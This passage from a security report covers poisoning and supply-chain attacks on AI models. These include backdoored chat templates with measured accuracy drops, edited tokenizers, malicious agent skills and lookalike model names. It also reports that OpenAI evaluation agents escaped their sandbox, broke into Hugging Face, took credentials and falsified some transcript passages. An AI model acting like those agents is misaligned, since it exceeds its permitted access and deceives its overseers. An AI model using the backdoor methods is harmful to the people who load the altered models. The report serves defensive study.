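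The choice of questions explains much of the range from 5% to 70%, and the definition of failure explains some of the rest. For instance, an answer can cite a source without endorsing its claims. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked 300 questions in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources connected to the Russian state, according to Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*, but that figure doesn't show how many answers endorsed what the sources claimed.

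Retesting old questions can also make chatbots look safer than they are. When an author at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried two of NewsGuard's questions, ChatGPT and Copilot called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. By then, fact-checks of those stories had filled the gap in online information. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had sent the company.

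Web search probably made chatbots easier to mislead. In NewsGuard's yearly comparison, reported by Mezha, the share of answers repeating false claims rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. NewsGuard attributes the rise to chatbots searching for answers to some questions about recent events that they had previously declined.

The tactic isn't only Russian. In a 2026 audit, NewsGuard found Copilot repeating a false story about a petition against Taiwan's president and citing a site from a network of 13 fake news outlets, reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* describes leaked documents, obtained by Bloomberg, in which a Kremlin-linked unit reports creating 200,000 German web pages to influence AI systems. Such documents are evidence of intent but poor evidence of success, because these campaigns often exaggerate their influence to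 justify their budgets, as Alyukov and colleagues point out.

The audits can't measure how many people were misled, because only the companies have records of what users ask. Google objected that the questions in the NPR test were rare and unlike normal use, and that is probably true of every audit here. A 70% failure rate on questions that almost nobody asks could do less harm than a 5% rate on common ones.

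### Open and curated corpora

In an openly editable corpus, anyone can try to meet the retrieval condition. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research that conservatively estimated an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. To poison a curated corpus, an attacker has to deceive the person who decides what goes in, get inside the organisation, or tamper with a source it already trusts.

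Curation can mean blocking known bad sources or admitting only approved ones. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports blocking EU-sanctioned domains and the Pravda network from a multilingual model's training data. Blocking also works for a search index, but only partly. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, though the result makes sense if the claims had already spread to sites that weren't on the list.

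Admitting only approved documents closes that route, but it also tends to leave fewer documents on each subject. A clinic's library might contain only one guideline on the blood thinner. If that guideline is wrong, whether through sabotage or a typing error, it will rank first every time and nothing in the prompt will contradict it. A vote among the retrieved passages can't help, because only one of them gives a dose.

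As with specialist models, the clinic therefore needs more than one independent source for any fact that would be dangerous to get wrong. Three leaflets that copied their dose from the same faulty table would outvote two correct ones, just as three planted pages would. A pharmacist can check for this in a small library, but someone who downloads a large corpus from a hub may not know whether a person reviewed the documents or a web crawler simply collected them.

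## Malicious uploads found on public hubs

Researchers built most of the poisoned modules described so far and tested them in private. Other people upload malicious files to public hubs, and several organisations have tried to count these files. Their totals vary from zero to more than 50,000, mainly because the organisations count different things.

### What each scan could see

A malware scan for a project called Malspark found five malicious models from two publishers on Hugging Face. Düzgün's count of 3.27 million public model repositories on the site, dated 26 November 2026, came from the same scan. By the next day, the five models had been downloaded 2,428 times. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so fewer people may have been affected.

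All five were GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories, or about 7%, held GGUF models. The scan looked for chat templates that secretly add instructions and for stray bytes after the end of the model's data. A program can be hidden there because the software that loads a GGUF model ignores anything outside the listed data. The safetensors loader rejects files with leftover bytes, so the check for stray bytes matters only for GGUF. Neither check examines what a model has learned, so an adapter trained to recommend the wrong drug in response to a trigger would have passed.

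Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives a far larger total. By 1 April 2025, the security firm had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories for Hugging Face, and it reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models. Its scanner treats any file that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the publisher intended. Honest publishers routinely produce such files, because older formats and unusual model designs allow or require them. The total is therefore closer to a count of models that require users to trust the publisher than to a count of attacks.

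The total also depends on how much the scanner can recognise. In an earlier round, Protect AI scanned more than 400,000 models and found 3,354, or about 0.8%, with functions that can run code. If each of the 51,700 models is a separate repository, they make up 3.7% of the repositories scanned by April 2025. Between the two counts, the firm added checks for more file formats and kinds of attack, so the rise may be weak evidence of more attacks. The Next Web (2026) cited the later total as evidence that the problem of malicious models had "scaled", but the total can't show that.

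Two other scans covered only the chat templates in GGUF files. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined about 156,000 models for the software company Splunk, using counts from January 2026. Most templates were duplicates, which left about 50 worth reading, and none was malicious. Hodgkinson called template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited". To save time, the tool fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which was enough to read the template but would usually miss a program hidden at the end.

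*Canary*, an anonymous and undated web page, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. Twenty tried to run code and four manipulated the model's answers. The template it describes in most detail came from a repository with "test" in its name, and the page presents its findings as prompts for review rather than verdicts. A scanner can't distinguish a researcher's experiment from an attack without information about who published the file and why.

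| Scan | Models or repositories covered | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million | Models with unsafe or suspicious features, including any ability to run code | 51,700 |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | about 156,000 | Malicious chat templates | 0 |
| *Canary*, undated | 185,000 | Chat templates with dangerous features | 24 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3.27 million | Malicious templates and hidden programs | 5 |

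A scan also covers only what is online that day. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories from one malware campaign two days before Düzgün's scan, so none of them could appear among the five. A low count can mean that few people upload malware or that the hub removes it quickly.

### Weight files that run code when opened

Pickle files are the oldest problem. Loading one runs whatever instructions it contains. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose weight files contained a reverse shell, malicious code that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on it. The models didn't imitate any popular release, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a working campaign.

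Hugging Face was running three scanners at the time, and all of them missed the malicious files. Two found no problem, and the third, Picklescan, apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. The files were damaged, but a damaged pickle can still run the instructions that come before the damage. According to *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply chain attacks, Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them, and Picklescan's developers improved its handling of broken files.

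Scanners raise false alarms too. JFrog, a security firm that also scans models for Hugging Face, cites a harmless test model that another scanner had marked "Unsafe". JFrog says its own method removes 96% of the false alarms on the platform. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but it is consistent with Protect AI's policy of flagging any ability to run code.

Safer formats have not displaced pickle. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). It also introduced a scanner and tested it on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. The scanner caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious models caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.966, against 0.776 for the best existing scanner. The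 comparison somewhat favours the new scanner because the malicious set included a kind of attack that the scanner's developers had discovered.

At that false-alarm rate, the scanner would wrongly flag about 67 of the 9,544 pickle models in the 929 repositories, which could easily exceed the number of real attacks among them.

### Loader code and library flaws

Some models have an unusual design and need their own Python code to build them in memory. The configuration file contains only data, but it specifies which code to run. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs that code only if the user has turned on a setting that allows custom code.

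On 24 November 2026, JFrog found an attacker using this route. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's report, a new account published what looked like a small Llama model. The model's configuration pointed to code that collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. A company that watches for connections to unknown servers might not notice, since its machines would contact only Hugging Face.

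The publisher was apparently an AI agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the machine that had created it and posted that machine's secrets online, including an API key, a database password and a task list. JFrog concluded from this leak, with high confidence, that the work came from ARTEX, an AI system for carrying out attacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog did not identify the person directing it.

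The first upload also contained two malicious pickle files and a chat template that tried to access the operating system. Current software blocks both by default. PyTorch, the library that reads most of these weight files, has blocked such pickles since version 2.6, and Transformers runs templates in a restricted environment. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

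That good outcome was partly due to the agent's mistake and JFrog's quick discovery. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the loader code in a fake "privacy-filter" repository carried real malware.

The custom-code setting protects users only if the library enforces it. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Pluto disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model run its publisher's code even with the setting off. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, explains that the library copied values from the configuration file into its internal settings without checking them. One of those settings could make the library fetch and run code from another repository on the hub without prompting or warning the user.

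The flaw affected only installations with an optional package that speeds up models on graphics processors. Users had downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times before a fix came out, but the number of machines at risk was much lower because that figure includes repeat downloads and installations without the package. Pluto showed that an attacker could use the flaw to steal cloud credentials, though Underhill reports demonstrations rather than attacks on real users. A clinic that had followed the standard advice to leave custom code switched off would still have been exposed until it updated the library.

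Chat templates caused a similar problem in 2024. A popular program for running GGUF models, llama-cpp-python, processed templates without restriction, so a malicious template could run commands on the computer. Its developers fixed this in May.

### Edited tokenizers

A model generates numbers, and the tokenizer converts each one into text using a vocabulary file. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, HiddenLayer, 2026) showed that an attacker can control part of a model's output by changing one entry in this file. If the entry for "5" produced "50" instead, a medical model could choose the right dose, but the user would read one ten times too high.

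Divyanshu demonstrated tokenizer edits that could be used to attack agents. One redirected every web address the model wrote through another server. Another replaced a harmless command with one that deleted a file, and a third made every tool call also run a command that sent out the machine's stored keys. The edits didn't change the weights, and the method worked with safetensors, GGUF and ONNX, another common model format. Fine-tuning normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so anyone who builds on a model with an edited tokenizer passes the edit on.

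This was a laboratory demonstration, and Divyanshu does not report finding an edited tokenizer in use by an attacker. The hubs' scanners might have missed one. ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers* reports that, according to HiddenLayer, no public automated scanner covered this kind of attack at the time. A user can check for it fairly easily by comparing the tokenizer with the base model publisher's original. Most fine-tuned models keep the same vocabulary, so any changed entry is worth investigating.

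### Poisoned chat templates

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how well an edited chat template works as a backdoor on 18 models from seven families. They edited each template to insert a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the user's question contained a common polite phrase.

The edited template produced the same prompt as the original unless the phrase was present. When it was, average accuracy on 500 factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one misstated the career an inventor's father had planned for him.

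| Model | Accuracy with the original template | Accuracy with the poisoned template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90% | 2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90% | 68% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 93% | 30% |

Within the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, larger models were more vulnerable. Fogel and colleagues suggest that this is because better models follow instructions more faithfully, and the hidden instruction is in the part of the prompt that models are trained to treat as authoritative. They didn't establish that this is the cause, and the two Qwen 3 models were less vulnerable than much smaller ones. In a second test, the poisoned templates made models include an attacker's web address in about 90% of answers when the address was visible and 81% when it was hidden in a comment. None of the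 models included the address without the trigger.

The same method worked on agents, though less consistently. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it hijacked two models in 61% and 69% of triggered tasks and Qwen 3 8B in 19%. Qwen often focused on the user's task or reached its token limit before it finished reasoning, but Fogel and colleagues don't regard this as a safety feature. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent test payment details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials without the trigger.

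Ordinary defences against prompt injection did little because they examine what users type or what an agent reads, not the template's text. One defence cut the hijacking rate on another benchmark from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They report that the site's scanners raised no warning, and show a completed scan for one of the models. When they reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025, it replied within a week that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

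By November 2026 attackers were using the method. In one of the two campaigns that Düzgün found, a phrase in the user's message makes the template instruct an agent to download and run a script, the pattern Fogel and colleagues had measured. The other campaign's models, called Mir2k, combined a poisoned template with a hidden Windows program. Dobler (2026) reports in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face has since blocked all five models. Faisal noted that one copy was still available on another hub, Ollama.

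Templates should be easier to police than weights because people can read them. Fogel and colleagues propose comparing each template with the one from the model's original developer. Many publishers change templates for good reasons, so a difference alone would not prove that a template is malicious, and a skilled attacker can disguise the added lines. But in April 2026 the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A small team could read all of them once and then check only new ones.

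### Instruction packages for agents

Agent skills are a newer kind of community contribution. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a job such as managing a calendar. The instructions enter the model's prompt, much as a retrieved document does, but the agent is supposed to act on them. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the public registry of skills for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June 2026.

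On 1 February 2026, the firm Koi Security disclosed that it had found malicious skills on ClawHub. Its audit found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, 335 of them from a single campaign, ClawHavoc (*SkillSieve*, 2026). By 5 February, the Chinese security firm Antiy had counted at least 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

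Later counts of malicious skills vary as widely as the counts of malicious models. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven registries and confirmed its findings by hand. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) scanned a snapshot of ClawHub from 20 April, ran the suspicious skills to see what they did, and then confirmed its findings by hand. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) relied on the labels ClawHub displayed.

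| Source | Skills examined | Share counted | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, in *SkillSieve* | 2,857 | 12% (341) | Malicious skills |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 0.3% (400) | Malicious skills, confirmed by hand |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 0.9% (627) | Malicious skills, confirmed by running and reading them |
| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | All that its crawl collected | over 30% | Labelled suspicious or malicious |
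| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 | 39% (24,148) | Flagged by at least one of three scanners |

Most of the gap comes from the label "suspicious". In Xiong and Zhang's data, one scanner based on a language model labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious. Many useful skills need to run commands or use passwords, so a scanner that treats those abilities as warning signs will flag a large part of the registry. Koi's 12% is high because it was measured early, when the registry was much smaller and in the middle of one large campaign, so it shouldn't be applied to ClawHub at its later size.

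Xiong and Zhang also checked the scanners against human judgement. Two reviewers read 180 skills and decided which gave real cause for concern. The language-model scanner had flagged 61% of those, VirusTotal (a service that combines many antivirus programs) 25%, and a scanner that searches for known patterns 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers thought about 24% needed a closer look. Their concerns went beyond malice, and the sample came from 276 skills that had not changed since March, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry. They still show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Feedback from other users offers little help, since 78% of listings had no stars and no comments.

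Removal seems to have worked better than detection. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills from the April snapshot were still identifiable in the registry, and all 23 carried a warning label.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were ordinary supply chain abuse from a few large campaigns. A few of the skills used attacks specific to agents. One made the agent fetch and run the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals.

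### Backdoors in the learned weights

All of these cases involve code, a text file or a lookup table around the weights, whereas the experiments with poisoned adapters concern the weights themselves. There appears to be no public report of a backdoor in the learned weights of a shared language-model adapter harming anyone. A search of arXiv for papers since June 2025 found only laboratory studies, but that search was narrow and would have missed an incident that appeared only in a company's report or a court filing. The nearest thing to a public case is PoisonGPT, a complete model whose creators tampered with its weights and uploaded it as a demonstration.

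The lack of reported malicious adapters is weak evidence that none exist, because nobody seems well placed to find them. Hub scanners don't test what an adapter has learned, and nobody seems to have published results from using adapter detectors on real uploads. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues consider it impractical to screen thousands of adapters by running them when the triggers are unknown.

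Victims are also unlikely to notice a backdoor. Malware leaves traces such as a strange network connection, a new file or an emptied wallet. If a backdoor made DoseHelper give a wrong dose, the clinic would see what looked like an ordinary language model error. Even a careful investigator might never reproduce the error without knowing the trigger. Users may also keep no record of which adapters they merged.

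If each poisoned adapter has a chance d of being publicly exposed, and exposures are independent, the chance that n poisoned adapters all go unreported is (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 50%, which might be reasonable for crude malware, five attacks would all go unreported only 3% of the time. If d is 1%, 50 attacks would all go unreported about 60% of the time. Nobody knows d for adapters, but it is surely much lower than for a program that steals passwords.

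There are also reasons to think such attacks really are rare. The attackers on Hugging Face and ClawHub mostly wanted credentials and money, and a malicious script gets those directly. A backdoor in an adapter takes more skill and works only if the right person loads the adapter and the trigger then appears. As long as the simple methods work, most criminals have little reason to switch. This argument is weaker for an attacker who wants to spread a false belief or get past a particular company's filter, and would prefer never to be discovered.

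Testing a random sample of real adapters would give better evidence than waiting for reports. If a perfect test found no backdoor in 300 of them, the share of poisoned adapters on the hub would very probably be below 1%. If the test caught only half of all backdoors, that limit would rise to about 2%.

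## Hijacked names, accounts and platforms

An attacker who uploads malware under an unknown name has to rely on people coming across it. They can avoid this problem by hijacking a trusted name or account, or by breaking into the hub itself. Checks that work against one of these methods often fail against another. For example, a careful user can spot a slightly wrong name, but can't detect an attacker who has taken over the right one.

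### Imitated names

In May 2026, a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. An account named Open-OSS had published it. The security firm HiddenLayer found that the account had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it, but in under 18 hours it had gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes.

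The name and the copied model card misled users, and the ranking made both seem genuine. Anyone who looked up OpenAI's own account on the hub would have found the real model and seen that Open-OSS did not belong to OpenAI. Pinning the fake model to one version would not have limited the harm, because its script fetched instructions from a web page outside Hugging Face. The attacker could change what the script did without changing any file in the repository or its hash.

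HiddenLayer found nearly identical code in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, under names resembling DeepSeek, Qwen and other model families. Some of the accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed that account, which suggests that the same people were behind both.

A campaign that began in September imitated small test versions of Qwen2, an older model from Alibaba. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the security firm Pluto found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The attacker targeted servers with graphics processors, which can mine cryptocurrency. The most popular repository contained no model, only code that installed a mining program and disguised it as part of the operating system. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the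 machine. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

Leaving custom code disabled would have stopped the code from running, and checking for weights would have exposed the most popular fake. Hugging Face's scanners missed the threat because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and didn't identify what the Python code did. Removing accounts does little to stop an attacker who can easily open new ones. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

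An academic study found 1,574 lookalike names that might be malicious. That number is hard to interpret because honest publishers routinely reuse famous names. For example, someone who retrains or compresses a Qwen model will naturally put "Qwen" in the new model's name. The account name is a better clue than the model name, since only one account can have the name "OpenAI".

### Whether popularity is evidence of safety

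Attackers can inflate the downloads and likes that users often treat as a sign that other people have tried a model and found nothing wrong. Of the 667 accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and some digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and some digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer concluded that the attacker had almost certainly inflated the downloads too. To reach the total, real users would have had to download the model nearly four times a second for 18 hours.

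The Qwen2 campaign gives little support to the argument that more users make a fault more likely to be noticed. Its most popular fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, yet Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Perhaps thousands of people ran the fake without noticing the miner, or perhaps automated systems made most of the downloads and few people looked. In either case, the download count did not measure how closely anyone had examined the code. Pluto also warned that downloads are not a count of infected servers.

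Popularity is evidence of safety only if malicious models become popular less often than benign ones. According to The AI Wire's figures, about 14.4% of models on Hugging Face have at least 200 lifetime downloads. Suppose that 0.1% of all models are malicious and that 14.4% of the benign ones reach 200 downloads. The table shows how the risk among models with at least 200 downloads depends on how many malicious models also reach that threshold.

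| Share of malicious models that reach 200 downloads | Share of models with 200 or more downloads that are malicious |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03% |
| 14.4% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.35% |
| 90% | 0.62% |

Choosing a popular model cuts the risk to about a third in the first row but makes it six times higher in the last. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but the malicious models found so far were not especially obscure. The five that Düzgün found averaged 486 downloads, and the 30 less popular Qwen2 fakes averaged roughly 120 to 150. This evidence probably exaggerates the popularity of malicious models, because researchers are more likely to notice one that many people download.

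A long record of steady use is harder to fake than a sudden burst of attention. An attacker can buy 18 hours of attention but can't speed up a two-year record, and users have time to complain while it builds. But a clinic looking for a dosing adapter can't rely much on either signal. An honest adapter on such a narrow subject might have 80 downloads, which someone promoting a fake could exceed in a minute. If the clinic picked the more popular of DoseHelper and Dose-Helper, it might well pick the fake.

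### Abandoned names

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "model namespace reuse" and demonstrated it in 2025 against cloud providers' model catalogues. Customers can deploy models directly from these catalogues, and some of the models were fetched from Hugging Face by name.

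Suppose the pharmacist changes jobs and deletes the account that published DoseHelper. When the clinic's server next restarts and requests the adapter, it gets an error, and somebody investigates. But if a stranger has registered the old account name and uploaded another DoseHelper, the server loads the stranger's file without an error. The same can happen after the pharmacist transfers the adapter to a colleague's account, because old code may still request it under its original name.

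A hijacked name is misleading because it is exactly the right name. A clinic that compared it with a hospital's instructions or a published paper would find the same name there and only become more confident. The account's age would reveal that a stranger had taken over the name, but software that fetches a model by name doesn't normally check the age.

If the clinic had pinned DoseHelper to a hash, its server would reject the stranger's file because the hashes would not match. A new user following an old tutorial has no earlier hash to compare, so the tutorial or catalogue would have to provide one with the name.

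Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warned that it remained a threat to any organisation that fetches models by name alone. A hub could remove the main danger by never letting anyone register a used name again. This would inconvenience a few honest people who want an old name back, but that seems a minor drawback. The rule would not help users of catalogues that had already copied a malicious replacement.

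### Stolen credentials

Software usually logs in to a hub with an access token, a string of characters that lets anyone who holds it act as the account's owner. People often leave tokens where others can find them. For example, OpenAI's technical report on a break-in by its own AI agents says that on 10 July 2026, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that their accounts could write to the hub, and shared the credentials with other agents.

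In May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face. In July, another agent used exposed credentials at a different service to add a new label to somebody's repository of container images, which are packaged copies of software. According to OpenAI, the agents used such accounts mainly to access or store material, not to poison models. An attacker who wanted to spread a poisoned adapter could search for tokens in the same way and keep the ones that belonged to trusted publishers.

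Hubs also hold many tokens themselves. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that in 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets on Spaces, its service for sharing AI applications. Users store tokens there so that their applications can log in to other services. A token could therefore be stolen from the platform even if its owner had kept it out of all public code.

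An attacker can also abuse an account that belongs to a service. In 2024, security researchers demonstrated an attack on a bot that converted models on Hugging Face to the safetensors format. The bot proposed its converted files to publishers, who had good reason to accept them because the new format is safer. A malicious change from the bot would have looked like routine maintenance. Publishers could have caught it by comparing the weights before and after, since conversion should not change them.

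An attacker with a stolen token uses the publisher's real account, so everything users can see about it is genuine, including its name, age, followers and good record. Users who had pinned the earlier file would be safe, but new users would have to rely on a signature. If the publisher kept the signing key next to the token, the attacker would probably get both.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

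Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and compromised parts of its production systems. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents reached it through a flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages. Some then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material useful for the test.

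The agents got in by uploading datasets, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically. Flaws in that process let them first read files on a server and then run commands. Hugging Face had processed untrusted files unsafely, as a user does by opening a stranger's pickle file.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

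By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained administrator-level access to a connected group of servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. One agent used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token and download a private benchmark file from a user's account. No password would have prevented this, because the agent didn't need to log in as the user.

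OpenAI first said that its models had breached Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face later specified that the agents had reached an internal database used for processing datasets, and that network restrictions had kept them out of the hub's main database.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from about 17,600 recovered actions. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or the related benchmark CyberGym. The agents also read some records of searches on the dataset server. OpenAI's report adds that agents read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset and copied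 a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. These rows may have come from the same five datasets, but neither account makes that clear.

### Whether the agents altered any models

Copying private data is a serious breach, but people who load models are in danger only if the agents changed files. In its first statement, Hugging Face made a weaker claim about models than about software. The company said it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. For public models, datasets and Spaces, it said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering", and it did not describe a check of every public model. By 27 July it was more definite, writing that the attack had affected no models, and no datasets apart from the five.

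OpenAI's account of the break-in is consistent with this. OpenAI reports that the agents created repositories, uploaded their own datasets and reused a public dataset repository to hold stolen data, but did not change a published model. They did modify one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change, which triggered an automatic process that ran their code. The proposal was closed without being merged, and nothing from it reached users.

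The evaluator METR sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their task did not include confirming OpenAI's report, so they did not independently establish that the models were untouched. After examining the agents' motives, they thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal its solutions. Neither aim would have given the agents a reason to poison strangers' models.

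The surviving records have gaps. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, because agents had learned to make one command look like another. Hugging Face was less exposed to this because it compared the agents' logs with its own, but its timeline covers only the actions it could recover.

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes agents that stored tools and stolen data in two public Hugging Face repositories. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 files from them, including working credentials, among them a cloud login that remained valid for several hours and a database login with no expiry date. Anyone who found the repositories in time could have used these credentials, possibly for a very different purpose from the agents'. HiddenLayer doesn't report that anybody did. It also found traces of a change to a container image but couldn't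 determine why the change was made.

Probably no public model changed. The accounts agree with one another, and the agents had no apparent use for a poisoned model. But most of the evidence comes from the two companies' own investigations, and an outsider could test this conclusion only by comparing today's files with hashes recorded before July.

Those hashes have to come from somewhere other than the hub, because an attacker who controls the hub could replace a file and also change the hash, download count and account age shown beside it. A clinic could still detect the change if it had saved DoseHelper's hash in its own records. It could also detect the change by checking the pharmacist's signature, provided the hub never held the signing key and the clinic had obtained the matching public key elsewhere.

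The same incident showed that an attacker can make a trusted name return the wrong file without compromising a hub. Many organisations keep copies of outside software on their own servers, as OpenAI did. An agent tampered with OpenAI's server so that a request for a trusted CyberGym container image could have returned the agent's image instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any system loaded the substitute. Requesting the image by name would not have exposed the swap, even with the original publisher's account secure, but specifying the original image's hash would have.

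## Silent updates to modules already in use

The file behind a module's name can also change without any break-in, because publishers can replace their own files. Most replacements are legitimate, as when the pharmacist retrains DoseHelper on newer guidelines. But an attacker can publish a module that looks harmless, wait for people to adopt it, and then change it.

### How a name becomes a file

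Each time a publisher saves changes to a Hugging Face repository, the hub records a commit, a snapshot of all the repository's files identified by a hash. The default branch, main, is a label that moves to each new commit the publisher adds to it. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the company's download library fetches the newest version of a model or dataset on main unless the user specifies another. The same line of code can therefore load different weights on different days. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in programs that use language models, lists the failure to specify a version as "No Model Version Pinning" and notes that a program's behaviour can change even when its source code hasn't.

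Users can choose a version with a setting called revision, which accepts a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Only the commit hash pins the module to one version. A tag is a label such as "v1.0", and the publisher, or anyone who steals the publisher's token, can move it to another commit. Bandit, a program that searches Python code for security mistakes, has a rule called *B615* that flags downloads with no revision, from main, or by version tag. Hugging Face's library accepts only the full hash, not the seven-character short form.

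According to an answer on Hugging Face's forum, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, when a user gives only a model's name, the library tries early on to identify the latest commit on the main branch, then uses that commit for the remaining steps. It also stores the commit hash with the downloaded files. A clinic that never pinned a version can therefore often look up which one its server last fetched, which would help after an incident.

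Nearly every example in Hugging Face's *Loading models* gives only the model's name, so people who copy the examples will probably not pin a version. The guide recommends loading models with custom code from a fixed commit, in case the code has changed. This advice should apply to weights too, since a retrained adapter can do harm without containing any code.

### What a pinned adapter leaves loose

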